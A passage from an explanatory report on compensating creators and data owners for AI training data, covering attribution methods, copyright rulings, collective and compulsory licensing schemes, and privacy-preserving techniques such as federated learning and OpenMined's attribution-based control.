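Here *p*_S is the probability that the model trained on group S produces the output, and *p*_0 is the probability for a model trained only on public-domain data. They calculate each owner's Shapley value from these figures, replace negative values with zero, and divide the revenue in proportion to the results. A developer with many customers could do this for a sample of outputs and apply the average shares to its total income.

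The researchers tested the scheme with paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. Four owners form only sixteen possible groups, so the researchers could train a model for each group. The scheme gave the largest share to the painter whose style an image was in, and divided the credit among the painters concerned when a request mixed styles.

The scheme worked less sensibly when nobody's data was relevant. In a test with four other brands' logos, it gave the four owners nearly equal shares when the request was for a Coca-Cola logo. Wang, Deng and colleagues consider this a good result because it favours no one. But the scheme divides the same amount of money whether the owners' data made the output a thousand times more likely or hardly affected it. The developer would need a separate rule to pay less when the data adds little.

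The developer also contributes, and the researchers suggest treating it as another participant without whom the data is worth nothing. In the example with A, B and C, the developer would then receive 55, A and B 10 each, and C 15. The developer and C split C's 30 equally, but the developer gets two-thirds of the 60 from A and B's duplicate data because it needs only one copy. In practice, the parties may bargain over the total paid to the data owners and use Shapley values only to divide it among them.

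Wang, Deng and colleagues expect the scheme to work best with a few owners. It could suit a consortium of five hospitals that train a model together, since they would need only 32 groups and could feasibly train a small model on each.

### What companies measure

Companies and researchers use "attribution" for several kinds of measurement. According to Keating and colleagues, the music-rights societies STIM and SOCAN and the companies Sureel and Soundverse have called for paying creators in proportion to their influence on AI outputs. Before signing up with a service, a musician would need to know whether it estimates the effect of training, looks for similar recordings or logs what the system used.

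YouTube's Content ID finds copyrighted music in uploaded videos and directs revenue to the owner. This works because the song is in the video, but a generated song may contain no recognisable part of the music that trained the model. Deng and colleagues found that computer measures of musical similarity had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.07 with the effects of retraining. The measures did identify the few most influential pieces, so they can help find copying, but paying by similarity would leave many contributors unpaid.

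The music company Neutune records inputs instead. Its generator, MixAudio, takes existing recordings as prompts and logs which one it used for each instrument. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work at Neutune, tested whether the logged recordings shaped the music. Replacing a prompt raised the similarity between the generated part's timbre and the new prompt's from 0.63 to 0.89, about the level expected when a part follows its prompt. In a search for copying that the log had missed, a detector flagged 59 of 994 generated parts, and listeners confirmed one as an unlogged reproduction.

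These logs are much more reliable than influence estimates, but they record only which music people choose as prompts. A guitarist whose recordings helped train MixAudio to produce guitar sounds gets no credit in the log if nobody chooses them. Neutune licenses its training music separately. Kim and colleagues say influence estimates are not yet reliable enough to base royalties on.

AI search engines can keep similar logs of the pages they look up. A log can record that the system fetched a gardening site's page, but not whether the page improved the answer. Google also tries to judge whether a page helped in its pilot for publishers, but it doesn't show them how it does so.

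For generated images, researchers have sped up attribution by training a model to imitate a slower method. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) warns that its model learns only to rank training images by influence and may lose how much influence each one had, which a payment scheme would need. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) advises caution in using such estimates to divide compensation.

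### Moving values, tiny shares and private records

Even a perfect measure would leave contributors with unpredictable incomes, because the value of their data depends on what else the developer has. In the earlier example, A's owner would earn 60 until B arrived and 30 afterwards, despite doing nothing differently. A writer deciding whether to spend a year on a new handbook can't know which other books developers will have when she finishes, so a payment that accurately reflects her contribution may be a weak reason to start.

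Most works would also earn very little. Suppose a developer shares $1 billion a year equally among 36 trillion training tokens. A book of 100,000 tokens would earn about $2.80 a year, and a forum answer of 200 tokens about half a cent. Some works would deserve far more than the average, but finding them would require accurate estimates of what each work added. Wang, Deng and colleagues expect very small sources to receive minimal and potentially noisy shares.

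Zhang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring whole catalogues. A record label could receive one payment for 10,000 songs, but it would still need a rule for dividing the money among its musicians.

Developers also control most of the evidence. An outsider can compare a generated song with existing recordings, but estimating influence requires the training data and the model's parameters. Deng and colleagues therefore want regulators to require access, and Zhang and colleagues call for independent auditors. But access may not be enough. In Keating and colleagues' experiment, the attributor had the real data and model and still paid the authors less.

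Often nobody has a complete record of whom to pay. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% lacked licence information. If a developer trained on a poem copied from a blog that had copied it from a magazine, accurately measuring the poem's contribution wouldn't identify the poet. Building models in separable parts, one for each owner, would make contributions easier to measure, but the developer would still need to know who owned the data in each part.

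### Simpler ways to divide the money

Equal shares need no attribution. With one payment per file, A, B and C would each receive 30, which happens to match the Shapley value. If A's owner added a copy, each file would receive 22.50, so A's owner would collect 45 and the owners of B and C would both receive less than before. Equal payment rewards people for registering many works, so an author might earn more from ten pamphlets than from one long book.

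A uniform contract also underpays people whose work is hard to replace. Zhang and colleagues predict that the musicians with the best alternatives will leave first, and that these will often be the most distinctive. Dai and colleagues drew a similar warning from their model about paying original and imitative creators the same price.

A developer can combine attribution with equal shares by identifying the works that most influenced each output and paying them equally. Deng and colleagues simulated this with 28,000 training pieces and 500 generated ones. The highest-paid 1% of training pieces received 60% of the money when only the most influential piece for each output was paid, but 2.6% when the top 500 shared it equally. Sharing more widely also reduces the effect of small ranking errors on payments, though it pays many pieces that may have contributed very little.

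Payment per use rewards popularity. Spotify pools its income and divides it according to each artist's share of plays. SoundCloud divides each subscriber's fee among the artists that person plays. Suppose Ann and Ben each pay $10, Ann plays one band 90 times, and Ben plays another band 10 times. Pooling gives Ann's band $18 and Ben's $2, while splitting each fee separately gives each band $10. An AI search engine could use either rule to pay for the pages it looks up. Both would encourage people to write pages that the engine fetches often, but would pay little for a rare-disease guide that three doctors consult in a year, however much it helps them.

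Payment for effort, such as the hourly rates Mercor pays its experts, doesn't require anyone to trace the work's later influence on a model. The developer takes the risk that the material proves useless, and has to check that people are working carefully. Payment for effort doesn't compensate people whose old posts are already in a training set, but it suits data that doesn't exist yet. A developer that needs a pathologist to label 500 skin images can agree on a fee with her before she starts, even though neither of them knows what any one image will add.

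## Should payment be bargained collectively or set by law?

A pathologist who labels skin images for a fee can turn the job down, so the developer has to offer enough to persuade her. A novelist whose books are already on sale can refuse only if the law stops developers from training on them without her permission. Without such a law, she has nothing to withhold, and neither would a large union of novelists.

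### What developers may take for nothing

American judges decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors: its purpose, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the work. In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court ruled within two days of each other that training on books was fair use, but for very different reasons.

The first ruling was *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It later bought millions of printed books, often second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Judge William Alsup found that training on books was "spectacularly" transformative, meaning it served a new purpose. He assumed that Claude would help people write competing books, but compared this to teaching schoolchildren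 to write well. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave anyone text copied from their books, and Alsup said such copying would have made the case different.

Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, rejected the comparison with schoolchildren in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). He wrote that one person with an AI model can produce countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual effort. He expects training on protected works without permission to be illegal in most cases, because a flood of AI writing would weaken the incentive to create. Meta won because the thirteen authors who sued offered no evidence of this, and the ruling affects only their claims.

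Under Chhabria's theory, the writers whom AI can most easily replace would have the strongest legal claims. He thought AI could badly hurt the market for ordinary spy novels and lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson, but probably not the market for Robert Caro's famous one. Dai and colleagues' model suggests that developers underpay original creators the most, so a court that followed Chhabria could leave out some of the creators who are most underpaid.

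Both judges refused to count lost training fees as harm to the authors' market. Counting them would be circular, since authors lose those fees only if the law already entitles them to charge. Alsup wrote that the market for licensing works for training "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit".

The two cases also show how free copies undermine negotiations. Anthropic hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. He wrote to major publishers about licences, but let the talks lapse and bought printed books instead. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. It found that individual authors usually held the training rights and that no organisation could license them collectively. Only one publisher proposed a price. Meta gave up on licensing after confirming that LibGen, the pirate library, already held most of the works certain publishers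 could offer. A collective could have saved Meta from having to find thousands of authors, but it would still have had to compete with free copies.

A developer will pay for a licence only what the licence saves it. Suppose a book is worth $5,000 to a developer, which could buy and scan a used copy for $20. If the developer is certain that training is fair use, it will pay at most $20 for a licence. If it sees a one-in-five chance that a court will later make it pay $3,000, it will pay up to $620. The price then depends mainly on lawyers' predictions and is a poor measure of how much the book improves the model.

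Chhabria thought that if developers need copyrighted works as much as they claim, they will find a way to pay for them. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) replies that cost and logistics might make a licensing market impossible, and questions whether such a market would encourage more writing. The group is right that these are separate questions, because a working market could pay the owners of old books a great deal without encouraging anyone to write new ones.

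Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court ruled for Thomson Reuters, the copyright owner. Ross had trained a legal search engine on about 25,000 memos. Contractors wrote the memos' questions with the help of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw service. The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use, because it served a very similar purpose and Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

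Ross's system returned passages from judges' opinions and generated no text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed this difference from generative AI, though copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues for copyright owners, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) considers the decision a disservice to fair use. The ruling seems most dangerous for a developer whose product serves the same purpose as its source, such as a chatbot that answers legal questions after training on a legal publisher's notes. It less obviously threatens a general model trained on novels.

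*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that American courts had still not settled the matter in November 2026. European courts have also reached different results. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics. The same month, London's High Court held that Stability AI's image model was not itself an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it.

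### A bargaining agent for every creator

Dai and colleagues argue that even with clear rights, a developer with little competition would pay too little. In the earlier example with one creator, the developer's flat rate left a surplus of 0.375 when 0.5 was possible.

One proposal is an intermediary that negotiates for all creators at once. It replaces the flat rate with a two-part contract that combines a payment for each unit of effort with a fixed sum. A per-unit rate of 1 brings out the efficient effort but, on its own, leaves the developer with no gain. The fixed sum can transfer some of the gain to the developer without affecting how hard the creator works, because it doesn't change with effort.

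Suppose each side would return to the ordinary market if the talks failed, and they split the extra 0.125 equally. The paper's formulas then give these results.

| | Developer sets a flat rate | Intermediary bargains |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.5 | 1 |
| Payment per unit of effort | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fixed sum from creator to developer | 0 | 0.3125 |
| Developer's gain | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| Creator's gain | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
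| Total surplus | 0.375 | 0.5 |

Any fixed sum between 0.25 and 0.375 would leave both sides better off than before, and their bargaining power determines where it falls.

Here the creator pays the fixed sum to the developer, although Dai and colleagues describe it as a licensing fee or a subsidy. Their formulas give this result whenever the developer could go back to buying from creators one at a time. The developer chose the low rate because it was more profitable than the efficient rate, so it won't pay the efficient rate without getting something in return. Creators might distrust a buyer who asked them for money, but an intermediary could deduct the sum and send the creator a single payment of 0.6875.

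The developer will pay a fixed fee on top only if the collective can stop it from buying elsewhere. Even then, the result depends on how much the members' work overlaps. At efficient rates, the thousand similar creators from the earlier example would earn about 0.09 between them for work worth 0.90, because each is easy to replace. If the developer could not buy elsewhere and had to split the surplus equally with their collective, it would owe them a further 0.39. Their combined income would then be about nine times what they earn in the ordinary market, but total surplus would rise by less than 1%.

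So a collective of ordinary creators could change who gets the money without much changing what people produce. The gain in quality comes mainly from original creators, who can increase their effort the most. Dai and colleagues would divide the creators' share of the surplus according to how much each person contributes to it as everyone's effort rises together from zero. If there were one original creator and the thousand similar ones, and nobody could earn money elsewhere, the original creator would receive about 37% of that share.

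### What the intermediary would have to know

Dai and colleagues assume that the intermediary knows every creator's originality, costs and how much each could earn elsewhere, and that it can observe their effort. In practice, a food writer knows better than any collective whether she tested a recipe or lightly reworded someone else's, and she has an incentive to claim that she tested it. If the collective can't tell, it may have to pay both kinds of writer the same rate. Original creators left for this reason in the paper's model of the market over time.

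The model also leaves out self-interested managers. A collective's staff might spend its income on offices and salaries, or favour the large publishers that elect its board. Dai and colleagues say they have a regulated intermediary in mind and present their mechanism as a benchmark, not a finished policy. A regulator can audit a collective's spending but would find it much harder to judge whether the collective has rewarded the right kind of originality.

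Setting the price may get harder over time. Dai and colleagues point out that a collective can start from what readers have long paid for books and newspapers. But if AI developers become the main customers for some kinds of writing, the collective will have no outside price to start from.

They also leave open whether creators would join voluntarily. If 999 of a thousand recipe websites form a collective and ask for higher fees, the developer can buy from the one that stayed out. A site with the only reliable record of local river levels might also stay out, because it could get more by negotiating alone. A voluntary collective can therefore be undercut by outsiders and lack the most valuable data. Compulsory membership would solve both problems, but it would force creators to sell through an agent they might not trust.

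### Blanket licences, from radio to AI search

Songwriters have bargained collectively for more than a century. A radio station can't negotiate with the writer of every song, so it buys a blanket licence from a collecting society such as ASCAP or BMI. The licence covers everything in the society's catalogue, and the society divides the income among its members, largely according to what stations play.

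A blanket licence suits nonrival goods because once a station has paid, playing another song costs it nothing, so it has no financial reason to leave out little-known songs. A developer that paid a single fee for a whole body of text would likewise have no financial reason to leave any of it out. But a station or small developer that can't afford the fee loses access to everything.

Dai and colleagues note that these societies exist mainly to reduce the cost of making deals, whereas the intermediary they propose would also have to stand up to a powerful buyer and reward originality. Some societies have begun to ask for a share of AI income. In 2024 Germany's GEMA proposed that developers pay 30% of their net income from generative music, and in 2025 Sweden's STIM began offering a licence for AI training.

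The most prominent attempt to extend the idea to the web is the Internet Licensing Collective. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) describes it as a publisher-led non-profit, and *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー* (久遠, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 media brands and publishers have joined. In November 2026 the collective announced its first licensee, Yahoo, which will pay a blanket fee to use members' content in its AI search engine, Scout.

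Guaglione (2026) interviewed the collective's co-founder, Doug Leeds, for *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*. Leeds would not say how much Yahoo pays, but the fee is a percentage of revenue, and that percentage rises as revenue grows, which protects new firms. Suppose a start-up earns $10 million a year and spends $8 million on everything except content. A fee of 25% would put it out of business, even though letting it read the pages costs publishers almost nothing. A fee of 10% would leave it with a profit of $1 million.

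According to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026), the collective pays publishers based on how the AI system used their content and whether it credited them. A publisher may receive less when the system only checks a fact against its page. This rewards visible use, which isn't always the most valuable. If a system corrects a drug dose in its answer after checking a medical site, that site may have contributed more to the answer than the sites it quotes.

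Yahoo is a fairly friendly first customer. It publishes a lot of news itself and was an early supporter of the licensing standard the collective grew out of. The deal shows that the collective can write a contract and sign up a buyer, but not that it can get money from a developer that would rather not pay. The Media Copilot also points out that AI platforms keep their user data, so members may have to rely on the licensee's figures for how often it used their work.

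Guaglione also reports an estimate by the publishing analysis firm Mather Economics that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. In three years, this could exceed the American display advertising market. Mather based the estimate on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue and a model that draws on scaling laws, the formulas that relate an AI model's performance to its training data. The estimate assumes that publishers can bargain effectively. No large developer has agreed to pay close to that much, and a developer that expects to win in court has little reason to.

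### Posting a price for crawlers

The collective grew out of Really Simple Licensing, or RSL, a standard that launched in September 2025. With an ordinary robots.txt file, a site can only request that crawlers stay away. With RSL, it can state terms that software can read, such as free use with credit, a subscription, a fee for each page copied, or a fee each time an AI answer draws on the page. The standard makes these terms easier to find but doesn't force anyone to accept them.

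Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of websites, can enforce a price more directly. In July 2025, it began a trial of "pay per crawl". When an AI crawler requests a page, Cloudflare's server can refuse and reply with the price. If the crawler repeats the request with an agreement to pay, Cloudflare charges the developer and passes the money to the site's owner.

Suppose a gardening site charges half a cent per page and two crawlers each fetch its 3,000 pages once a month. The site earns $30 a month without hiring a lawyer. But if a thousand other sites also explain how to prune roses, its owner has no more bargaining power than before.

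Like a subscription, payment per crawl suits retrieval better than training, because a developer that pays half a cent to copy a page once can train ten models on it. As with any block, a developer can avoid paying by hiding its crawler's identity or by copying the page from another website.

### Data unions and data exchanges

A data union pools its members' personal data and sells access on their behalf. Vana is one version, and its typical contributor receives a few dollars. Driver's Seat, an American cooperative, collected trip records from ride-hailing drivers in order to sell the analysis to city planners and share the profits.

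A union could also reduce the harm from data externalities. If it represented both Alice and her sister Beth from the earlier example, it would count Beth's loss of privacy as well as Alice's, and the platform could not offer enough to buy Alice's data. But the union would have to include nearly everyone whose data resembled its members', because it could do little for Beth if Alice didn't join.

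China has tried to organise the data trade through exchanges, which local governments sponsor in cities including Guiyang, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Sellers list data products, and the exchange checks where the data came from and records the sale. In 2022, the central government set out separate rights to hold data, to process it and to sell products made from it, partly so that firms could trade without first settling who owned the data.

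China's National Data Administration estimated that the country's data sales exceeded 160 billion yuan (about $22 billion) in 2024. The exchanges accounted for a little over 30 billion yuan, including deals that firms negotiated elsewhere and then registered. About four-fifths of the trade by value took place without them, even after years of official support. An exchange can verify a seller and provide a standard contract, but each seller still bargains alone, and owners still have reasons to hesitate, such as the risk of helping a rival or losing control of a copy.

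### Licences that owners cannot refuse

Governments can give developers a compulsory licence, which lets them use protected works without permission in return for a payment set by law. The United States has had one for recordings of songs since 1909, after player pianos disrupted the market for sheet music. Anyone may record their own version of a released song if they pay the songwriter the official rate.

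That rate also shows how inflation can erode a fixed price. It stayed at two cents per copy from 1909 until 1978, while consumer prices rose more than sixfold. A modern law can require regular reviews, but then publishers and developers will spend money trying to influence each one.

In December 2025, a committee set up by India's commerce ministry proposed a compulsory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and owners could not opt out. Developers that sell AI products would pay a percentage of their global revenue, at a rate set by a government-appointed body. A new central organisation would collect the money and distribute it through societies for writers, musicians and other groups. Creators outside these societies could register their works and claim a share. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, objected and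 preferred to let developers train freely unless owners opted out.

At a hypothetical rate of 1%, a start-up with $2 million in revenue would pay $20,000 a year and a company with $20 billion would pay $200 million. Since the charge doesn't depend on which works a developer uses, developers have no reason to leave any out, which is good for access to existing data. But a company that trained mostly on its own factory records would owe the same share of its revenue as one that relied on novels, unless the rules made an exception. A charge on global revenue may also be hard to collect from a company with few assets in India.

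A compulsory licence can still be fair to individuals. When American online radio services use recordings under such a licence, 50% of the royalties go by law to the owner of the recording, 45% to the featured artist and 5% to backing musicians. An AI law could likewise reserve part of the income for the people who wrote the articles and took the photographs. This would help less with works whose creators nobody can identify.

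### Extended licences, levies and bargaining codes

An extended collective licence is a milder form of compulsion. Suppose a society represents 6,000 of a country's 10,000 photographers and agrees a licence with a developer. The law extends that licence to the other 4,000, who are entitled to payment but may opt out. Nordic countries have used the method for decades, and Norway's National Library relies on it to put copyrighted books online for readers in Norway. Spain drafted a decree in 2024 to allow such licences for AI training, but dropped it in early 2025 after many creators objected that societies they had not joined would license their work.

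A levy is a charge on a product that people use to copy or exploit protected works, whether or not anyone can trace the copying. Germany has charged makers of recording equipment since the 1960s, and collecting societies distribute the money. With a levy on AI revenue, no one would have to measure each work's contribution. The levy would be closer to a tax than a price, and a country could spend some of the money on new work. France already requires a quarter of its private copying levy to go to cultural projects, including performances and artist training.

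Under a bargaining code, the parties negotiate the price, and an arbitrator decides it if they fail to agree. Australia's 2021 code covers platforms and news publishers. Each side submits a final offer and the arbitrator chooses one, which discourages extreme demands because the more reasonable offer should win. Google and Meta signed deals with publishers before the government formally applied the code to either company. Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals.

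Canada passed a similar law in 2023. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, while Meta avoided paying by no longer showing news in Canada. An AI developer could likewise avoid paying by dropping Canadian or Australian publishers from its search results. Avoiding payment for training data would be harder, because the developer can't easily remove what a model has already learned.

Governments still disagree over which of these methods to use. European Union law allows commercial developers to mine lawfully accessible works unless the owner has opted out. For online works, the opt-out must be machine-readable. In a non-binding resolution in March 2026, the European Parliament called for fair payment for creators but rejected a single flat-rate licence for all training. The British government had favoured a copyright exception with an opt-out, but said the same month that it no longer had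 a preferred option. The White House recommended that Congress leave fair use to the courts and consider letting copyright owners bargain together without breaking competition law.

### Who gets paid, and for what

The table tests each arrangement against three questions.

| Arrangement | Does it reach small producers? | Does it reward new work? | Does it create a seller monopoly? |
|---|---|---|---|
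| Voluntary collective | Yes, if they join | Mostly when it licenses retrieval | Possibly, if nearly everyone joins |
| Pay per crawl | Yes, but often for very little | Yes, when crawlers return for new pages | No |
| Data union | Yes, usually for small sums | Only if it pays for continuing supply | Only if it signs up most similar people |
| Data exchange | Rarely, since most sellers are organisations | Depends on each contract | No |
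| Compulsory licence | Yes, if they register | Depends on how it divides the money | A single collector, but the state sets the price |
| Extended collective licence | Yes, including non-members | Depends on how it divides the money | Usually, within one type of work |
| Levy | Depends on who distributes it | Yes, if part of it funds new projects | No, since nobody bargains |
| Bargaining code | Mostly helps established publishers | Only if publishers spend the money on it | Partly, if publishers bargain together |

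Small producers gain most from arrangements with standard terms, because nobody has to negotiate over a single blog. But these arrangements can include small producers without giving them a meaningful income. If a collective spends $5 to verify each member's identity and bank details, it can't usefully pay someone who has earned 46 cents.

Most proposals pay too little attention to rewarding new work. Suppose a fund distributes $1 million a year equally among all registered works, 10 million old and 500,000 new. Each work earns about 9.5 cents, and over 95% of the money goes to the owners of older works. If the fund set aside half its income for the year's new works, each of them would earn $1. Owners of older works would receive about half as much as before, and many would call that unfair, but the cut couldn't reduce the number of older works because they already exist.

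A rule that favours new work also attracts people who produce it cheaply. An AI model can write 500,000 articles in an afternoon, so the fund would have to exclude AI-generated text or pay by use. Retrieval fees are a little less vulnerable to this problem, since search companies have some reason to avoid useless pages, but the fees pay only for new work that people ask about.

A collective must control enough of the data supply to counter a powerful developer, but that control also lets it overcharge weaker developers. Rival collectives don't necessarily solve this problem. If a developer needs both books and scientific journals, and separate collectives control them, each collective can demand most of what the finished model is worth. Together, they may charge more than a single collective would.

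American competition law usually forbids competing sellers to fix a common price, although the Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that music societies' blanket licences are not automatically illegal. Dai and colleagues think AI intermediaries would probably need an exemption written into law. Under court settlements dating from 1941, the music society ASCAP must license any radio station that asks, a federal judge sets the fee if the two can't agree, and songwriters remain free to license their songs directly. A developer could safely deal with a large data collective on the same terms. But the developer could also buy directly from individual members for less, which would limit how much the collective could raise their pay.

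## Can owners sell the use of data without handing over a copy?

A collective can get a hospital a better price for its skin images, but once the developer has a copy, the hospital can no longer control what happens to it. Trask and Strahm want the hospital to keep the images and sell only their use. Their design goal, which they call attribution-based control, requires that data owners can choose which predictions their data supports and that users can choose which sources their predictions draw on.

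Under the first requirement, the hospital could let a dermatologist use its images to diagnose a mole but refuse to let an insurer use them to set a premium. Under the second, the dermatologist could ask for a prediction based only on images from hospitals that confirm their diagnoses with a microscope.

With an ordinary model, a data owner has to support every prediction the model might ever make, or none. OpenMined, a non-profit that Trask directs and where Strahm heads policy, calls this problem "use bundling" in *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* (2025). OpenMined argues that most owners now choose none but would support some predictions if they could pick. This argument assumes that loss of control is the main thing holding them back.

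Control could also turn a one-off sale into continuing income. If each prediction needs the owner's permission, the owner can charge for each one, much as musicians earn royalties when their songs are played. The hospital could charge a clinic two cents and a drug company two dollars for the same kind of prediction. It would also have a reason to keep adding new images if they brought in more requests.

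### Training where the data sits

Federated learning sends the model to the data. A coordinator gives every hospital the same starting model, each hospital trains it briefly on its own images, and the coordinator averages the results. The usual rule is

w = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × *w*ₖ

where *w*ₖ is the value of a parameter after training at hospital *k*, *n*ₖ is the number of images there, and *n* is the total. Suppose three hospitals hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 images, and training leaves one parameter at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The coordinator sets it to 0.44 and sends the new model out for another round.

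The images never leave the hospitals, but the parameters the hospitals send back can still reveal something about them. Secret sharing hides each hospital's contribution from the coordinator. Suppose two hospitals want to add 40 and 25 without revealing either number, using arithmetic that keeps only the last two digits of any sum. The first hospital splits 40 into 73, 58 and 9, which add up to 140, and so to 40. The second splits 25 into 12, 91 and 22. Three servers each receive one piece from each hospital and add the two, getting 85, 49 and 31. These add up to 165, and so to 65, which is the right total. No server can recover either hospital's number unless all three pool their pieces.

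Homomorphic encryption achieves something similar by calculating on encrypted numbers, so only the holder of the key can read the result. Another option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's operator can't look inside. Before sending anything, the hospital checks a signed report of which program the enclave is running. It has to trust the chip maker instead of the operator. Wagh, Stibler and colleagues (2025), in *Private Map-Secure Reduce*, warn that enclaves can leak information through side channels, such as how long a calculation takes.

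These methods protect the calculation but not its result, which may still reveal something about a patient. Differential privacy addresses this by adding noise. In its basic form, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε. That factor is about 1.11 when ε is 0.1 and about 20 when ε is 3, so a higher ε gives much weaker protection. The noise can also hide rare diseases. If only one patient in the collection has a certain tumour, a model that must behave almost the same without her record can't learn much from it.

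A hospital could use all of these methods and still have no say over what the finished model does. OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* makes this point about privacy technology in general. It says hospitals refuse to join AI projects because they worry about control as well as privacy.

### Models that come apart by source

Retrieval is the simplest way to keep sources separate. The hospital stores its case reports on its own server, and the model looks them up when it needs them. If the hospital disconnects the server, later answers can't draw on those reports. OpenMined's position paper cites RETRO, which used a large text database and matched GPT-3's performance with 7.5 billion parameters, about 25 times fewer than GPT-3. But RETRO's parameters were also trained on the same text, so deleting a document from the database would not have removed everything the model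 had learned from it.

FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, trains a separate set of parameters on each owner's data. Each owner starts from the same public model and trains an extra module, called an expert, on its own data. The developer then joins the experts into one model, with a router that selects which experts to use for each piece of text. Anyone running the model can switch an expert off without retraining the rest. Across 31 tests, the combined model scored 41% higher on average than the public model alone. The researchers assembled the "private" collections themselves as stand-ins, so the experiment shows that the design works but not that real owners would take part.

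A developer that receives a copy of the hospital's expert can keep using it after the hospital objects. The hospital therefore has to run the expert on its own server, or in an enclave that enforces its rules. OpenMined accepts this and argues that AI should become a live network that queries each source in place, instead of a file that people can copy.

OpenMined also proposes using differential privacy to decide what belongs in each part of a model. Patterns that many sources share, such as grammar, would survive the noise that differential privacy adds and go into a common core, while facts that only one source holds would be lost in the noise and stay in that source's module. The paper lists three assumptions that still need testing: that a network can separate common knowledge from the rest, that developers can divide the rest by owner, and that the pieces work well when recombined.

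Even if all three hold, the division may work badly for hospitals. An irregular border is a warning sign of melanoma in every hospital's images, so a model could learn it in the common core. OpenMined considers attribution less important in the core because nobody owns grammar or arithmetic. But thousands of doctors labelled the images that taught the model to recognise melanoma, and under this design their hospitals might be paid only for what was unusual about their collections.

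### One hospital's scans

Wagh and colleagues at OpenMined have designed a market for requests of this kind. A developer that wants to train on a hospital's million skin images would first post a proposal stating the calculation, the deadline, the minimum number of participants and the budget. The hospital's server would then check the proposal against the hospital's rules, which might bar any result that contains personal information or require at least 100 institutions to take part.

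The developer would then try out its program on mock images and pay for a test on the real ones. It would learn how much the real images improve its software without receiving them, which would greatly ease Arrow's paradox about selling information. But mock data can mislead. When LinkedIn let outside researchers study 70 million events from its feeds without seeing the raw records, Wagh and colleagues found that the real data had many more extreme values than the mock data, and the researchers had to revise their analysis through repeated requests.

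If the test went well, the hospital would train an expert on its own machines and could charge a fee for doing so. Under ordinary federated learning, it couldn't charge again after that, but with attribution-based control it would also earn money when others used the expert. When a doctor in another city uploaded a photograph of a mole, the system would send the encrypted photograph to the hospital's enclave. The enclave would check that the request came from a clinic, return a prediction and record the charge.

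The hospital would earn $20,000 a year from a million predictions at two cents each. Renting a suitable chip all year at $2.50 an hour would cost about $22,000, so the hospital would lose money before paying any staff. If the same chip could handle ten million predictions, the hospital would earn $200,000 at little extra cost. Smaller hospitals could share a machine, but a data collection that few people use would still earn very little.

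Dividing payment among the experts that contribute to a prediction is easier than dividing it among contributors to an ordinary model, because the developer can switch off one expert and compare the results without retraining. But if two hospitals have similar images, each can seem worthless by this test because the other's expert remains, as happens with duplicates under leave-one-out. Even though each hospital controls its own data, users could also bargain down either one's price by threatening to use the other.

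Some contributors might earn almost nothing if payment depended on how much weight their models received in a combined answer. Wagh and colleagues combined six language models as if different organisations owned them, keeping each model's workings private. Together, the models answered 87.5% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 84.8% for the best model alone, but three of the six received virtually all the weight.

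### What the protection costs

The measured overhead of these technologies varies widely, though Trask and Strahm call it "comparable to what we already accept for HTTPS", the encryption that protects web pages on their way to a browser. The accuracy figures below come from OpenMined's position paper and were measured on MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits.

| Method | Measured cost |
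|---|---|
| Secure enclave on an NVIDIA H100 chip | Less than 7% slower for most language-model requests |
| Federated learning, when participants' data differ | Accuracy falls from 98.7% to 96.3% |
| Differential privacy during training | Accuracy falls from 98.3% to 90% |
| PATE, which adds noise to votes from separate models | Accuracy falls from 99.2% to 98.5% |
| Secret sharing among 1,000 participants | About 59 seconds to calculate one average |
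| Homomorphic encryption of a small language model | About 10 minutes for one short text |

The claim is reasonable for enclaves but wrong for homomorphic encryption. The ten-minute figure comes from THOR, a 2024 system that Wagh and colleagues cite. THOR took that long to run a 2018 language model that normally needs a fraction of a second. HTTPS adds little computation because it encrypts data only in transit, and the receiving computer decrypts the data before working on it.

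Some of the other drawbacks depend on design choices. The 90% accuracy came from a strict privacy setting (ε = 0.5), and the same researchers reached 97% with a looser one (ε = 8). The 59 seconds probably include a good deal of waiting for computers on the network. A developer that wanted low overhead today would use enclaves for most of the work and accept the risk that someone breaks into the chips.

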